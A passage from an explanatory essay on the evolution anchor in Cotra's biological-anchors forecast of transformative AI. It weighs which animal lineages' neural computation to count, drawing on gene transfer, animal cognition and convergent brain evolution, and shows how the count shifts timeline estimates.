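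If there were no hard steps, most planets like Earth would eventually produce intelligence, and the correction for failed planets would be small. The correction for failed lineages could still be large, because a planet with a million species can be likely to produce intelligence even if each species has only a tiny chance. Someone could therefore consistently count nearly all the failed lineages on Earth and almost no failed planets.

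Later work is divided. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites Mills and colleagues' criticism of an assumption about evolution in a 2021 model, and proposes a simpler three-parameter model. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea that some steps are intrinsically hard, but replaces the usual list with two, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each needs a code, something to interpret it, and a process that keeps the two working together. All three have to develop at once because none is useful without the others.

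Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture, supported by a game-theory model and not by the timing of events. If they are right, the only hard step since the first neurons came very late. The n = 1 row would then apply, with every failed trial counting in full, but only for lineages that were in a position to develop language. These might include a few hundred species of primates and some other large-brained animals, but would not include nematodes. Counting those lineages would raise the lineage-only total to between 10^38 and 10^39 FLOP.

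## Whether other species' evolution fed into the human line

Lineages evolving in parallel can do better than a set of separate trials if they exchange useful genes. Bacteria do this through horizontal gene transfer, in which DNA passes between organisms other than from parent to offspring. On average, about 10% of the protein-coding genes in a bacterial genome were recently acquired from other bacteria this way (Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues, *Massive inter-animal horizontal gene transfer contributes to stress tolerance*, 2026). If animals shared genes as freely, an improvement that began in an insect could end up in a primate, and the insect's brain would have been part of the evolutionary search that produced ours.

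Other animals could also have contributed without passing on any genes, because the predators, prey and rivals around an animal affect which kinds of brain survive.

### Why an insect's improvement stays with insects

Suppose a mutation lets a fly remember smells for longer. The mutation can spread only through eggs and sperm, so it reaches only flies that can interbreed. A primate that eats the fly digests its DNA. Even if some of that DNA got into one of the primate's cells intact, it would still have to enter the nucleus and join a chromosome, and the cell would have to be one that gives rise to eggs or sperm. *Could Horizontal Gene Transfer Explain 5S rDNA Similarities* identifies the envelope around the nucleus and the separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body as likely reasons such transfers are rare.

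A gene that got through might still do nothing useful, because the fly's better memory depends on how the gene's protein works with many others in a fly's nerve cells.

### Interbreeding with close relatives

Closely related populations can share genes by interbreeding. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of humans, split from the ancestors of modern humans about 450,000 to 800,000 years ago. In Boles (2026), *Why do so many people have Neanderthal DNA?*, the geneticist David Reich explains that modern humans spreading out of Africa interbred with Neanderthals in the Middle East. People of non-African descent get about 2% of their genome from Neanderthals, or about 400 of their 20,000 genes.

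| Source of the DNA | Who carries it | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Most people outside Africa | About 2% |
| Neanderthals | Some African populations | About 0.2% |
| Denisovans | Papuans | 3% to 4% |
| Denisovans | South and East Asians | Under 1% |
| An unknown lineage | Every population studied | About 0.5% to 1% |

The African and Papuan figures come from *An Archaic Reference-Free Method to Jointly Infer Neanderthal and Denisovan Introgressed Segments*, and the South and East Asian figure comes from *Mapping the gene regulatory landscape of archaic hominin introgression in modern Papuans*. The last row is newer and less certain. It comes from a 2026 analysis of 503 present-day genomes, which Krywko describes in *Everyone alive may carry DNA from a ‘ghost lineage’ of human ancestors*. The analysis found DNA from a lineage that probably split from ours more than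 500,000 years ago and matches no sequenced fossil. Some of this DNA lies around *FOXP2*, a gene linked to speech. A biologist outside the team warned that any such method produces false positives, so the result needs confirmation.

Little of the inherited DNA has a known connection to intelligence. Reich mentions variants that affect pigmentation, the severity of COVID-19 and, in Tibetans, life at high altitude. According to the study of Papuans, selection removed archaic DNA from much of the genome, but an unusual amount remains near immune genes.

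Counting these relatives in full would hardly change the lineage-only tally. Suppose that Neanderthals, Denisovans and the unknown lineage each had a million members with modern-sized brains for 700,000 years. Each group would have performed:

2.2 × 10^13 seconds × 10^6 people × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2.2 × 10^34 FLOP

Together they add less than a tenth to the tally of 8 × 10^35, and their real populations were probably much smaller.

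Interbreeding may also have continued for a while after the human and chimpanzee lines began to separate. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* reports DNA evidence of this, and estimates for the split ranging from 5 to more than 10 million years ago. Earlier ancestors presumably had close relatives too. If ten other species could breed with the human line at any given time, and each performed as much neural computation as the human line did, including them would raise the total to about 8 × 10^36 FLOP.

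### Gene transfer between distant animals

Genes occasionally pass between much more distantly related species. Kapoor and colleagues searched the genomes of 54 species of flies and mosquitoes for genes that look more like those of other organisms. In a fungus gnat, *Bradysia coprophila*, they found 1,517, or 9.2% of its protein-coding genes. More than three-quarters of these resemble the genes of other animals. Just over half resemble those of springtails, tiny soil animals whose ancestors split from those of insects more than 450 million years ago.

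Contamination from other soil animals could produce a similar result, but 96% of the genes also appear in a separately sequenced genome of the same species. The team put eight of the genes into fruit flies or yeast and found evidence that they help make an essential molecule and protect against poisons such as arsenic and cyanide. Other transferred genes seem to help the gnat break down food. The gnat is exceptional, though. An initial screen flagged 10.5% of its genes, compared with an average of 1.7% in flies and mosquitoes outside its family.

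Transfers to the human line seem to be much rarer. In *Horizontal transfer and evolution of transposable elements in vertebrates*, Zhang, Peccoud and colleagues (2020) searched 307 vertebrate species for transfers of "jumping genes", pieces of DNA that can move or copy themselves within a genome. They found at least 975 transfers between lineages that had split more than 120 million years ago. Ray-finned fishes, the group that includes most living fish, were involved in 94% of them. Only 24 involved mammals or birds, although these made up 218 of the species. The method couldn't detect transfers between two placental mammals or between two birds, so those may be more common. But ordinary genes cross between species far less often than jumping genes do.

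Claims that ordinary human genes came from distant species have often failed on closer inspection. The 2001 paper on the human genome reported that 223 genes had come from bacteria, but other researchers soon refuted this. In *Expression of multiple horizontally acquired genes*, Crisp, Boschetti and colleagues (2015) proposed that 145 human genes had come from distant species, including 17 of the original 223. In *Horizontal gene transfer is not a hallmark of the human genome*, Salzberg (2017) re-examined those 17 and the 28 strongest new candidates and found little or no evidence for transfer.

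A better candidate is the gene for IRBP, a protein that moves light-sensitive chemicals between cells in the eye. *Horizontal transfer of vertebrate vision gene IRBP into the chordate ancestor* (Redmond and McLysaght, 2023) discusses evidence that an ancestor of vertebrates acquired the gene more than 500 million years ago. The donor was a bacterium, which has no neurons and so adds nothing to any of the tallies.

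Suppose, however, that one human gene in 20,000 came from a nematode species. One nematode species performs about 10^35 FLOP over the whole period. If we count that computation in proportion to the species' share of human genes, it adds 5 × 10^30 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the lineage-only tally. Sharing genes is therefore a reason to count close relatives for perhaps a few million years after they split from the human line, but not to count the world's nematodes.

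### Other animals as part of the test

An owl that eats the slowest-witted shrews changes the next generation of shrews without giving them any genes. If the surviving shrews are better at avoiding owls, the owls that hunt more cleverly may raise more young, which makes owls harder for shrews to avoid. This contest could produce better brains in both owls and shrews.

An experiment with guppies supports the first step. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal and colleagues (2015) put guppies they had bred for large or small brains into six semi-natural streams with predatory pike cichlids, and counted the survivors every week for five months. Large-brained females had 13.5% higher survival than small-brained females. Brain size made no detectable difference to male survival, possibly because the large-brained males were also more colourful and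 easier to see.

Killifish in Trinidad show the opposite pattern. In *Predator-driven brain size evolution in natural populations of Trinidadian killifish*, Walsh and colleagues (2016) took fish from places with and without predators and raised two generations in the laboratory, so that any remaining differences would be genetic. Males from places with predators had smaller brains, and females showed no difference. The result fits Shulman and Bostrom's point that intelligence is worth less to animals that are likely to die soon.

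Parasites may also favour smaller brains. In *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* (2016), Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn transplanted scales between guppies. The small-brained fish reacted more strongly to the first transplant, which suggests that larger brains come with a somewhat weaker immune system. So viruses may have done little to improve mammals' brains, even though they drove a good deal of adaptation in mammals' proteins.

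Fossils give some evidence about rivals. Bertrand and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, scanned mammal skulls from the period after the extinction of the large dinosaurs. At first, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains. About 10 million years later, several groups independently evolved brains that were larger relative to their bodies. The team attributes this change to fuller ecosystems and stronger competition. The timing fits this explanation, but skulls can't show which animals competed or what they competed for.

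Diet seems to have influenced primate brain size more than other species' brains did. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that fruit-eaters tend to have larger brains than leaf-eaters. If larger brains were favoured because they helped primates find fruit, the selection pressure came from plants, which have no neurons to count.

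González-Forero and Gardner (2018) modelled the energy costs and benefits of a growing human brain in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. The model best reproduced human brain and body sizes when 60% of the challenges were ecological, such as finding and preparing food, 30% involved cooperation and 10% involved conflict between groups. The cooperation and conflict were with other people, whose brains are already included in a count of human ancestors only. Other animals account for only part of the ecological challenges. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that much of the selection on human brains didn't depend on other animals' intelligence.

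### The missing environment

Where other animals did matter, a rerun of evolution needs something to take their place. This is part of a wider criticism of the anchor, that simulated neurons need a world to respond to. Sempere compared this to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which needs a simulated board as well as a model that chooses moves. Jennifer Lin made a similar criticism and added that each brain would need at least the parts of a body that let it sense and act. She thought the simulation could take a significant fraction of the total compute, but gave no figure.

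Ahuja and Schmidt used two existing simulations to estimate how much computation a simulated physical environment would take. Computers that can run the video game Minecraft have a top speed of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer used for simulating the atmosphere reached 4 × 10^13. Over 10^16 seconds, the rounded length of time in Cotra's calculation, these machines would perform 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. The second figure is too high for the atmosphere alone, because the supercomputer needed only 25 minutes, or about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, to simulate a day. At that rate, simulating 10^16 seconds would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

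All of these are less than a millionth of the lineage-only tally. But a Minecraft computer runs a world for one player, and giving one to every member of the ancestral population since the first vertebrates would take 5 × 10^36 FLOP, about six times the lineage-only tally. Neither simulation includes realistic animal brains.

### How many other brains the environment needs

A human ancestor never met most of the animals alive at the time. A shrew-like mammal had to deal with its insect prey, its predators and its competitors for food, but not with nematodes on the seabed or insects on another continent.

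For a rough estimate, suppose that 100 other species influenced the human line's evolution at any given time, and that each performed as much neural computation as the human line. The second assumption is reasonable because species with larger brains tend to have smaller populations, a pattern that also holds along the human line. The 100 species would then add 100 × 7.7 × 10^35, or about 8 × 10^37 FLOP.

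| What the environment includes | Computation added (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Physical surroundings only (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 |
| 10 other species | 8 × 10^36 |
| 100 other species | 8 × 10^37 |
| 1,000 other species | 8 × 10^38 |
| All insects near each small mammal | 3 × 10^39 |
| Cotra's count of all animals | 10^41 |

The row for insects is a deliberately high estimate. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 insects, spread evenly over the world's land, come to about 70,000 per square metre. If each small mammal on the human line had 1,000 square metres to itself, that area would hold 70 million insects. At 10^8 FLOP/s each, their brains would perform about 7,000 times as much computation as the mammal's. But most of those insects would live in the soil or otherwise never meet the mammal. If whole species were counted instead, about 130,000 of them would have to matter to the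 human line at every date to reach 10^41 FLOP.

A defender of the whole-biosphere tally could reply that the neighbouring species depended on other species in turn. If each of the 100 species depended on another 100, with no overlap, the environment would include 10,000 species and take 8 × 10^39 FLOP to simulate. One more step would bring the total to a million species and more than 10^41 FLOP. Food webs overlap a great deal, so the real numbers would grow more slowly. The influence also becomes less specific with distance. A nematode might affect a shrew by changing how many beetles the shrew can eat, but a simulation could set that number directly without running any nematode brains.

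### Cheaper substitutes

A simulation may not need to include the brains of neighbouring species either. A simple program could make an owl-shaped object dive at anything that moves, which would be enough to test whether a shrew can escape. But an owl that never changes becomes an easy test once the shrews have adapted to it. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by training a model against copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

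Shulman and Bostrom go further and doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. Engineers would need computing power to simulate the realistic world that evolution already had. They could instead design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving more than fast reflexes or excellent eyesight. Testing an animal's abilities might also take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole lifetime.

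The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes simple agents evolving in an artificial world. They move around a grid, gather food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce with random changes to their neural networks. Simulating such a world takes very little compute, but surviving in it requires much less than human intelligence, so the example doesn't show how simple an environment could be and still produce human intelligence.

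Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life, and gave up after about 15 hours. They also objected that a smaller, redesigned world would no longer anchor the estimate to what evolution actually took. Owls, for example, evolved with brains, even if a simple program could replace an owl in a simulation. An estimate of the computation that went into human evolution should therefore include neighbouring species, which raises the lineage-only figure to about 10^38 FLOP if 100 species mattered. A developer who can replace those species with simple programs or copies of the model might need little more than the original 8 × 10^35 FLOP.

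## What intelligent animals outside the human line show

Lineages that never reached human-level intelligence add to the computation needed to rerun evolution only if they had some chance of reaching it. One way to judge that chance is by how intelligent they became. Animals outside the human line have evolved separately for up to 600 million years, so if their evolution was a search for intelligence, some of them should be intelligent by now.

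Intelligent animals outside the human line include octopuses, crows, parrots, elephants and dolphins, which can all solve unfamiliar problems. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. How independent these cases are depends on how long ago each group split from the human line.

| Group | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Share of the lineage-only tally performed before the split |
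|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 | At most 2% |
| Crows and parrots | About 320 | 11% |
| Elephants | About 100 | 65% |
| Whales and dolphins | About 90 | 70% |

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, and nematodes also descend from it. Nearly everything in an octopus's brain therefore evolved separately from ours. Elephants are weaker evidence that intelligence can evolve independently, because their ancestors were already mammals when they split from ours.

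### What the animals can do

Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) ran one of the more careful octopus experiments, reported in *Pull or Push?* They first taught seven wild-caught octopuses to open an L-shaped container with shrimp inside, then stuck the container through a tight hole in a clear partition. Octopuses instinctively grab and pull, but pulling didn't work, so the animal had to lever the container around its corner. Once an octopus could do this reliably, the team replaced the partition with an opaque one, then turned the container upside down, and finally changed its orientation at random.

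All seven octopuses mastered every stage, though they usually slowed down when the task changed and then recovered. Six met the standard for the random stage on the first day, and they did about equally well with all four orientations, which suggests that they had learned a general method rather than one fixed movement.

Seven animals is a small sample, and octopuses don't do well at everything. In an earlier experiment, they failed to learn to pull a lever for food. The *NSF Workshop Report*, from a meeting on measuring animal intelligence, notes that much of the older octopus research is anecdotal. It also suggests that octopuses may fail some tests because the tests don't suit them.

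Some of the best evidence of planning comes from the crow family. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, describes an experiment in which eight scrub-jays learned that one room would have breakfast and another would not. One evening, without warning, they received food they could store. They hid about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about five in the other. They weren't hungry at the time and had never had a chance to learn by trial and error where storing food would be useful.

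Other evidence from birds comes from individuals. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Alex, an African grey parrot, could count and identify objects.

Experiments on elephants and dolphins also tend to be small. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo a large mirror. One of them repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror. Reiss and Lori Marino had reported in 2001 that two bottlenose dolphins used a mirror to inspect marks on their bodies. Researchers disagree about what the mirror test measures. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that also uses evidence of tool use, number sense and empathy to argue that elephants are comparable to great apes.

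A much larger comparison covered 567 animals of 36 species. In one of its two tasks, an animal had to reach around the side of a clear cylinder to get food instead of bumping into the front. The species with the largest brains did best, and social group size made little difference. *The comparative science of "self-control"* welcomes the study's scale but disputes that it explains how self-control evolved. The correlation with brain size is more useful for the evolution anchor, and it gives some support to treating large-brained groups differently from small-brained ones.

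### Whether birds and mammals evolved intelligence separately

Size can't be the whole explanation, because crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees on many tests, even though their brains weigh 25 grams or less and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams. Bird brains are also arranged differently from mammal brains. Mammals do much of their reasoning with the neocortex, an outer sheet with six layers of neurons. The neocortex is part of the pallium, a region that all vertebrates have. In birds, most of the pallium consists of clusters of neurons without such layers, and many of these clusters belong to the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR).

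Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute about how these structures are related. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten found that circuits in the DVR resemble those in the neocortex and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they evolved separately.

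The answer affects the count. If Karten was right, the circuits for complex thought already existed 320 million years ago, and crows and humans both inherited them. If Puelles was right, such circuits evolved at least twice.

*Science* published three papers on the question in February 2025. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. All three animals have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The team marked new neurons at different ages to see when each group appeared.

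The neurons that receive the signals form first in the chicken's DVR, but in the mouse's neocortex they form after other neurons. The last neurons to form in the mouse's neocortex combine signals, while the last in the chicken's DVR don't join the circuit. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryo, as Puelles had said. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved their similar design separately.

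The second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), compared cell types. It first appeared as a preprint, with data on gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult chickens. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, had clear counterparts in mice. Excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, were similar to those in mice in the region used for remembering places but had diverged in much of the rest of the pallium.

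The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. It also found that inhibitory neurons were very similar in birds and mammals, while excitatory neurons ranged from similar to quite different.

Specialists still read these results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains, thought the findings were closer to Karten's view. In *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (2021), Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues had already suggested that birds and mammals each developed similar abilities from circuits they had both inherited.

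He, Streelman and Qiu (2026) add to the evidence for a shared inheritance in *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*. They compared 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, from the sea lamprey, a jawless fish, to humans. All eleven had the same main cell types. About 500 million years of evolution had mostly changed how each type works, without creating new types.

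Birds are therefore separate trials for only some steps. Evolution seems to have assembled the advanced circuits separately in birds and mammals, but the cells in those circuits are much older than the split between the two groups. Crows are good evidence that vertebrates with an ordinary forebrain can evolve intelligence by more than one route. They don't show how hard it was to evolve that forebrain, and octopuses are a better test of that.

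### Nervous systems that stayed small or shrank

Nematodes have had as long as octopuses to evolve a large brain, but *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, while an octopus's brain has about 140 million. *Ascaris*, a parasitic nematode that can grow to about 30 centimeters, has 298 neurons, although its lineage probably separated from that of *C. elegans* hundreds of millions of years ago.

Other lineages lost neurons. Sea squirts are the closest living relatives of vertebrates, much closer to humans than octopuses are. A young sea squirt swims like a tadpole and has a simple brain, but when it settles on a rock for life, it breaks down much of its nervous system. Myxozoans, a group of tiny parasites, descend from jellyfish-like animals that had neurons, but they have lost all of theirs. *Megaphragma*, a parasitic wasp smaller than some single-celled organisms, has about 7,400 neurons, less than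 a hundredth as many as a honeybee.

Small invertebrates, above all nematodes, make up nearly all the animals in the whole-biosphere tally, and they show the least sign of evolving toward intelligence. This is not an evolutionary failure, since a parasite living inside its food, for example, has little use for a large brain.

A small nervous system can do more than one might expect. *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study* found that *C. elegans* often moves on from a patch of food without eating it, apparently because it may find better food later. The study likens this to delayed gratification, which few animals show in standard tests, and suggests that either the behaviour requires less complex cognition than people thought or people have underestimated the worm. The first explanation seems more likely, since a simple rule based on recent meals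 could produce the same behaviour.

### What convergence rules out

Shulman and Bostrom use intelligent animals outside the human line to get around the observation selection effect. A civilisation is bound to find intelligence among its own ancestors, but it isn't bound to find it on other branches of the evolutionary tree. We can therefore learn something from octopuses and crows about how hard intelligence is to evolve that we can't learn from our own existence.

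The inference works by elimination. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, split equally among five possible barriers. If evidence from octopuses and crows rules out two of them, such as learning and tool use, the remaining three have a combined probability of 30%, compared with 50% for no barrier. The chance that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve then falls to 30/80, or about 38%.

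The first of Shulman and Bostrom's three caveats is that other brain designs may not scale up. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by making it bigger. Similarly, an octopus's brain might use methods that work well for hunting crabs but wouldn't produce general intelligence in a larger brain. This concern applies more to octopuses than to crows, whose circuits resemble those of mammals.

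Second, all these lineages share the same early luck. They all evolved on Earth and inherited neurons from the same ancestors. Some less visible inheritance may have mattered too, as with eyes. Mills and colleagues report that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that every one of these lineages already had light-sensitive proteins called opsins and a gene called *PAX6* that helps control how eyes develop. The count may therefore make eyes look easier to evolve than they are. The wormlike ancestor may likewise have had some rare feature that made large brains possible later.

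Several lineages can also benefit from the same lucky event later in their history. Mammals' brains grew relative to their bodies only after the large dinosaurs went extinct. If clever land animals could not have evolved without that extinction, then crows, elephants and humans all depended on the same asteroid impact. Octopuses are again a more independent case, though the extinction also affected sea life.

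The third caveat is that no second lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so there could still be a very hard step between a crow and a person. Shulman and Bostrom reply that humans may have reached that level first and then prevented other species from doing so. This doesn't explain why octopuses, with a head start of many millions of years, didn't reach it before humans. But if they had, they would be the ones asking this question, and they would probably find no other civilisation either. The absence of a second success is therefore only weak evidence for or against a hard step.

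In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists the three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step after the level of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain. In the last case, the luck came so early that nematodes benefited from it as much as humans did.

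### Counting only the large-brained groups

On this evidence, there is a good case for counting mammals, birds and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) as trials, and a weak case for counting most small invertebrates. Fish, reptiles and amphibians are in between, because they are less often clever but have the same main types of forebrain cell as mammals.

The next table estimates what these groups would add at full weight. The populations are rough assumptions and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The brain speed for fish, reptiles and amphibians is the zebrafish value from the lineage-only tally, and for mammals and birds it is the mouse value. For cephalopods, it is an octopus's neuron count multiplied by about 1,000 FLOP/s.

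| Group | Million years | Animals alive at a time | FLOP/s per brain | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 520 | 10^14 | 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^40 |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 350 | 10^12 | 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^38 |
| Mammals | 220 | 10^11 | 10^12 | 6.9 × 10^38 |
| Birds | 150 | 10^11 | 10^12 | 4.7 × 10^38 |
| Cephalopods | 300 | 10^12 | 10^11 | 9.5 × 10^38 |
| Total | | | | 1.9 × 10^40 |

Adding all vertebrates and cephalopods raises the total for human ancestors alone from 8 × 10^35 to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a factor of five below Cotra's 10^41. Leaving out worms hardly lowers the estimate because fish are so numerous.

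The result for fish depends heavily on the assumed number of fish and the compute per neuron. With 10^13 fish instead of 10^14, they would contribute 1.6 × 10^39 FLOP. The calculation also assumes 1,000 FLOP/s per fish neuron, whereas Cotra's figure for *C. elegans* implies about 33. At that rate, even 10^14 fish would contribute only about 5 × 10^38 FLOP.

A stricter count would include only crows, parrots, elephants, whales and octopuses, the groups with the best evidence of intelligence. If each of the five groups performed 10^22 FLOP/s for 30 million years, together they would add about 5 × 10^37 FLOP. That rate is equivalent to ten million elephants each computing at the speed of a human brain, or a billion crows each at a hundredth of that speed.

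| What is counted | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Human line only | 8 × 10^35 |
| Human line and the five cleverest groups | 5 × 10^37 |
| All mammals, birds and cephalopods, with the human line | 2 × 10^39 |
| All vertebrates and cephalopods, with the human line | 2 × 10^40 |
| Cotra's count, based on nematodes | 10^41 |

A developer rerunning evolution couldn't choose which groups to simulate based on how they later turned out. The ancestor of octopuses and humans was a small worm, which is a reason to count small animals in full during the early period, before any lineage had a large brain. If small animals were already as numerous as nematodes are today, counting them from 600 to 520 million years ago would add 2.5 × 10^40 FLOP, though there may have been far fewer. The argument is much weaker for later periods, because a developer could see that nematodes had stayed at 300 neurons and stop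 simulating them.

Convergence also lowers the estimate because the computation needed for one success is roughly the total divided by the number of successes. Over the 2 × 10^40 FLOP performed by vertebrates and cephalopods, at least five clever groups evolved outside the human line, or one for every 4 × 10^39 FLOP. If crows and parrots count as one success, and elephants and whales as another, there were three, and each took about 6 × 10^39 FLOP. This applies only up to the level of a crow or an elephant. Evolution has gone from there to human-level intelligence once, so we can't tell from these animals how many failures to expect in that last step.

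## How much the choice of count changes AI forecasts

The counts so far range from about 8 × 10^35 FLOP for human ancestors alone to 10^41 for all animals. The appropriate count depends on whether a forecaster uses it as a ceiling on the compute developers will need, a best estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution, or a rough guide to how hard intelligence is to find.

Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* uses the evolution anchor as a ceiling, an amount of computation that would almost certainly be enough. On Cotra's projections, a developer in 2100 could afford as many computations as all animals in history performed, which is one of Karnofsky's reasons for putting the chance of transformative AI by then at about two in three. Counting every animal suits this use because an overestimate still works as a ceiling, whereas a count that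 leaves out necessary failures may be too low.

A best estimate can be wrong in either direction, so it should count only the relevant share of brains. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between what it took evolution to produce human intelligence and what it would take people to reproduce it with modern technology, using a process like evolution. Both estimates should include lineages that had a chance of success, but only the first has to include the brains of neighbouring species.

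Computation per success, among lineages that had some chance of evolving intelligence, is the useful measure of how hard intelligence is to find. Counting only human ancestors can't provide this figure, because it leaves out every lineage that failed.

### The effect inside Cotra's model

Three of Cotra's six anchors differ only in their horizon length, which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A grammatical mistake shows up within seconds, but the results of a business plan can take years. Cotra gave the anchors these middle estimates and weights:

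| Anchor | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (hours to decades) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

With the lineage-only tally, the evolution anchor drops below the long-horizon anchor but is still about 27 times as large as the medium-horizon one. Lowering it by a full six orders of magnitude, to 10^35, would make it only about three times as large as the medium-horizon anchor.

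The overall forecast changes much less. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail towards smaller amounts, so it already allowed for results near 10^36. If the distribution were an ordinary bell curve of that width, moving its centre from 10^41 to 8 × 10^35 would add at most 39 percentage points to the probability that any given amount of compute is enough. The anchor has a weight of 10%, so the overall probability would rise by at most about 4 points.

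Under Cotra's assumptions, a developer could reach a target five orders of magnitude lower about 12 years sooner. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years from 2025 and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. For the evolution anchor, she also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two years. Together, these trends reduce the gap between what a developer can buy and what the target requires by a factor of ten every 2.4 years. Once spending reaches Cotra's cap of 1% of the largest economy's output, five orders of magnitude take about 19 years. The difference affects only the tenth of the forecast that rests on the evolution anchor.

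Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the evolution anchor to 10^36 FLOP by 2100. Counting only human ancestors therefore has about the same effect as assuming that all of this progress had already happened by 2020.

### Why a lower count could delay the forecast

The evolution anchor's 10% weight depends on its being the highest anchor. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, and about a 90% chance that the evolution amount or less would be, so the evolution anchor got the 10% difference. That 10% represents cases where developers need more than the long-horizon amount, which the evolution anchor no longer covers if it falls below the long-horizon estimate.

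Anyone who lowers the anchor must therefore decide how to handle those cases. One option is to add their 10% to the probability that developers need more compute than any anchor predicts. In Cotra's model, that outcome means no transformative AI this century.

A lower count would raise the forecast, but moving the evolution anchor's weight to "more than any anchor predicts" could cancel out that gain. Epoch AI gives the model's overall probability of transformative AI by 2100 as about 78%. According to a comment under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's answer to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the evolution anchor alone implies about a 50% chance this century. Its weight is 10%, so it contributes about 5 of the 78 percentage points. Lowering the anchor and keeping its weight would raise the total to at most about 82%, while moving the weight would lower it to about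 73%.

The choice of count matters more to people who rely heavily on the evolution anchor. Sempere thought the anchor had been a particularly strong argument for people who otherwise doubted that transformative AI would come this century. For someone who gave it all the weight, counting only human ancestors could raise the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 50% to nearly 90%.

### Cotra's reasons for leaving the anchor at 10^41

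Cotra considered lowering the anchor's centre, since engineers could easily improve on evolution, for instance by using smaller populations. She left it unchanged, partly to keep the report simple and to allow for computation she might have missed.

One reason was that Cotra found it strange to give the evolution anchor a lower estimate than the long-horizon anchor. The long-horizon anchor assumes that developers train models with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's settings in the direction that reduces its errors, while the evolution anchor assumes a less efficient search. The other reason was that some machine learning researchers would want to argue that developers need far more computation than all animal brains performed. Cotra disagreed, but thought the evolution anchor should allow for their view.

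These are reasons against assuming that engineers can improve on evolution, but they don't show how many animals belong in the original sum. If the right sum for evolution is 10^36, the long-horizon estimate may be too high. The second reason still supports keeping a high anchor in the model, whatever it is based on.

### How a ceiling spreads out the probability beneath it

The count can also matter to someone who doesn't use Cotra's weights. In the discussion under Karnofsky's reply, one commenter argued that the height of a ceiling on the compute needed affects how likely any smaller amount is to be enough. If you know only that the compute needed lies between what developers have already tried and the ceiling, a reasonable first guess gives each order of magnitude in between the same probability. Each gets 5% if there are 20 of them and 2.5% if there are 40.

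The next table applies this to ceilings of 10^35 and 10^41 FLOP, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known training run.

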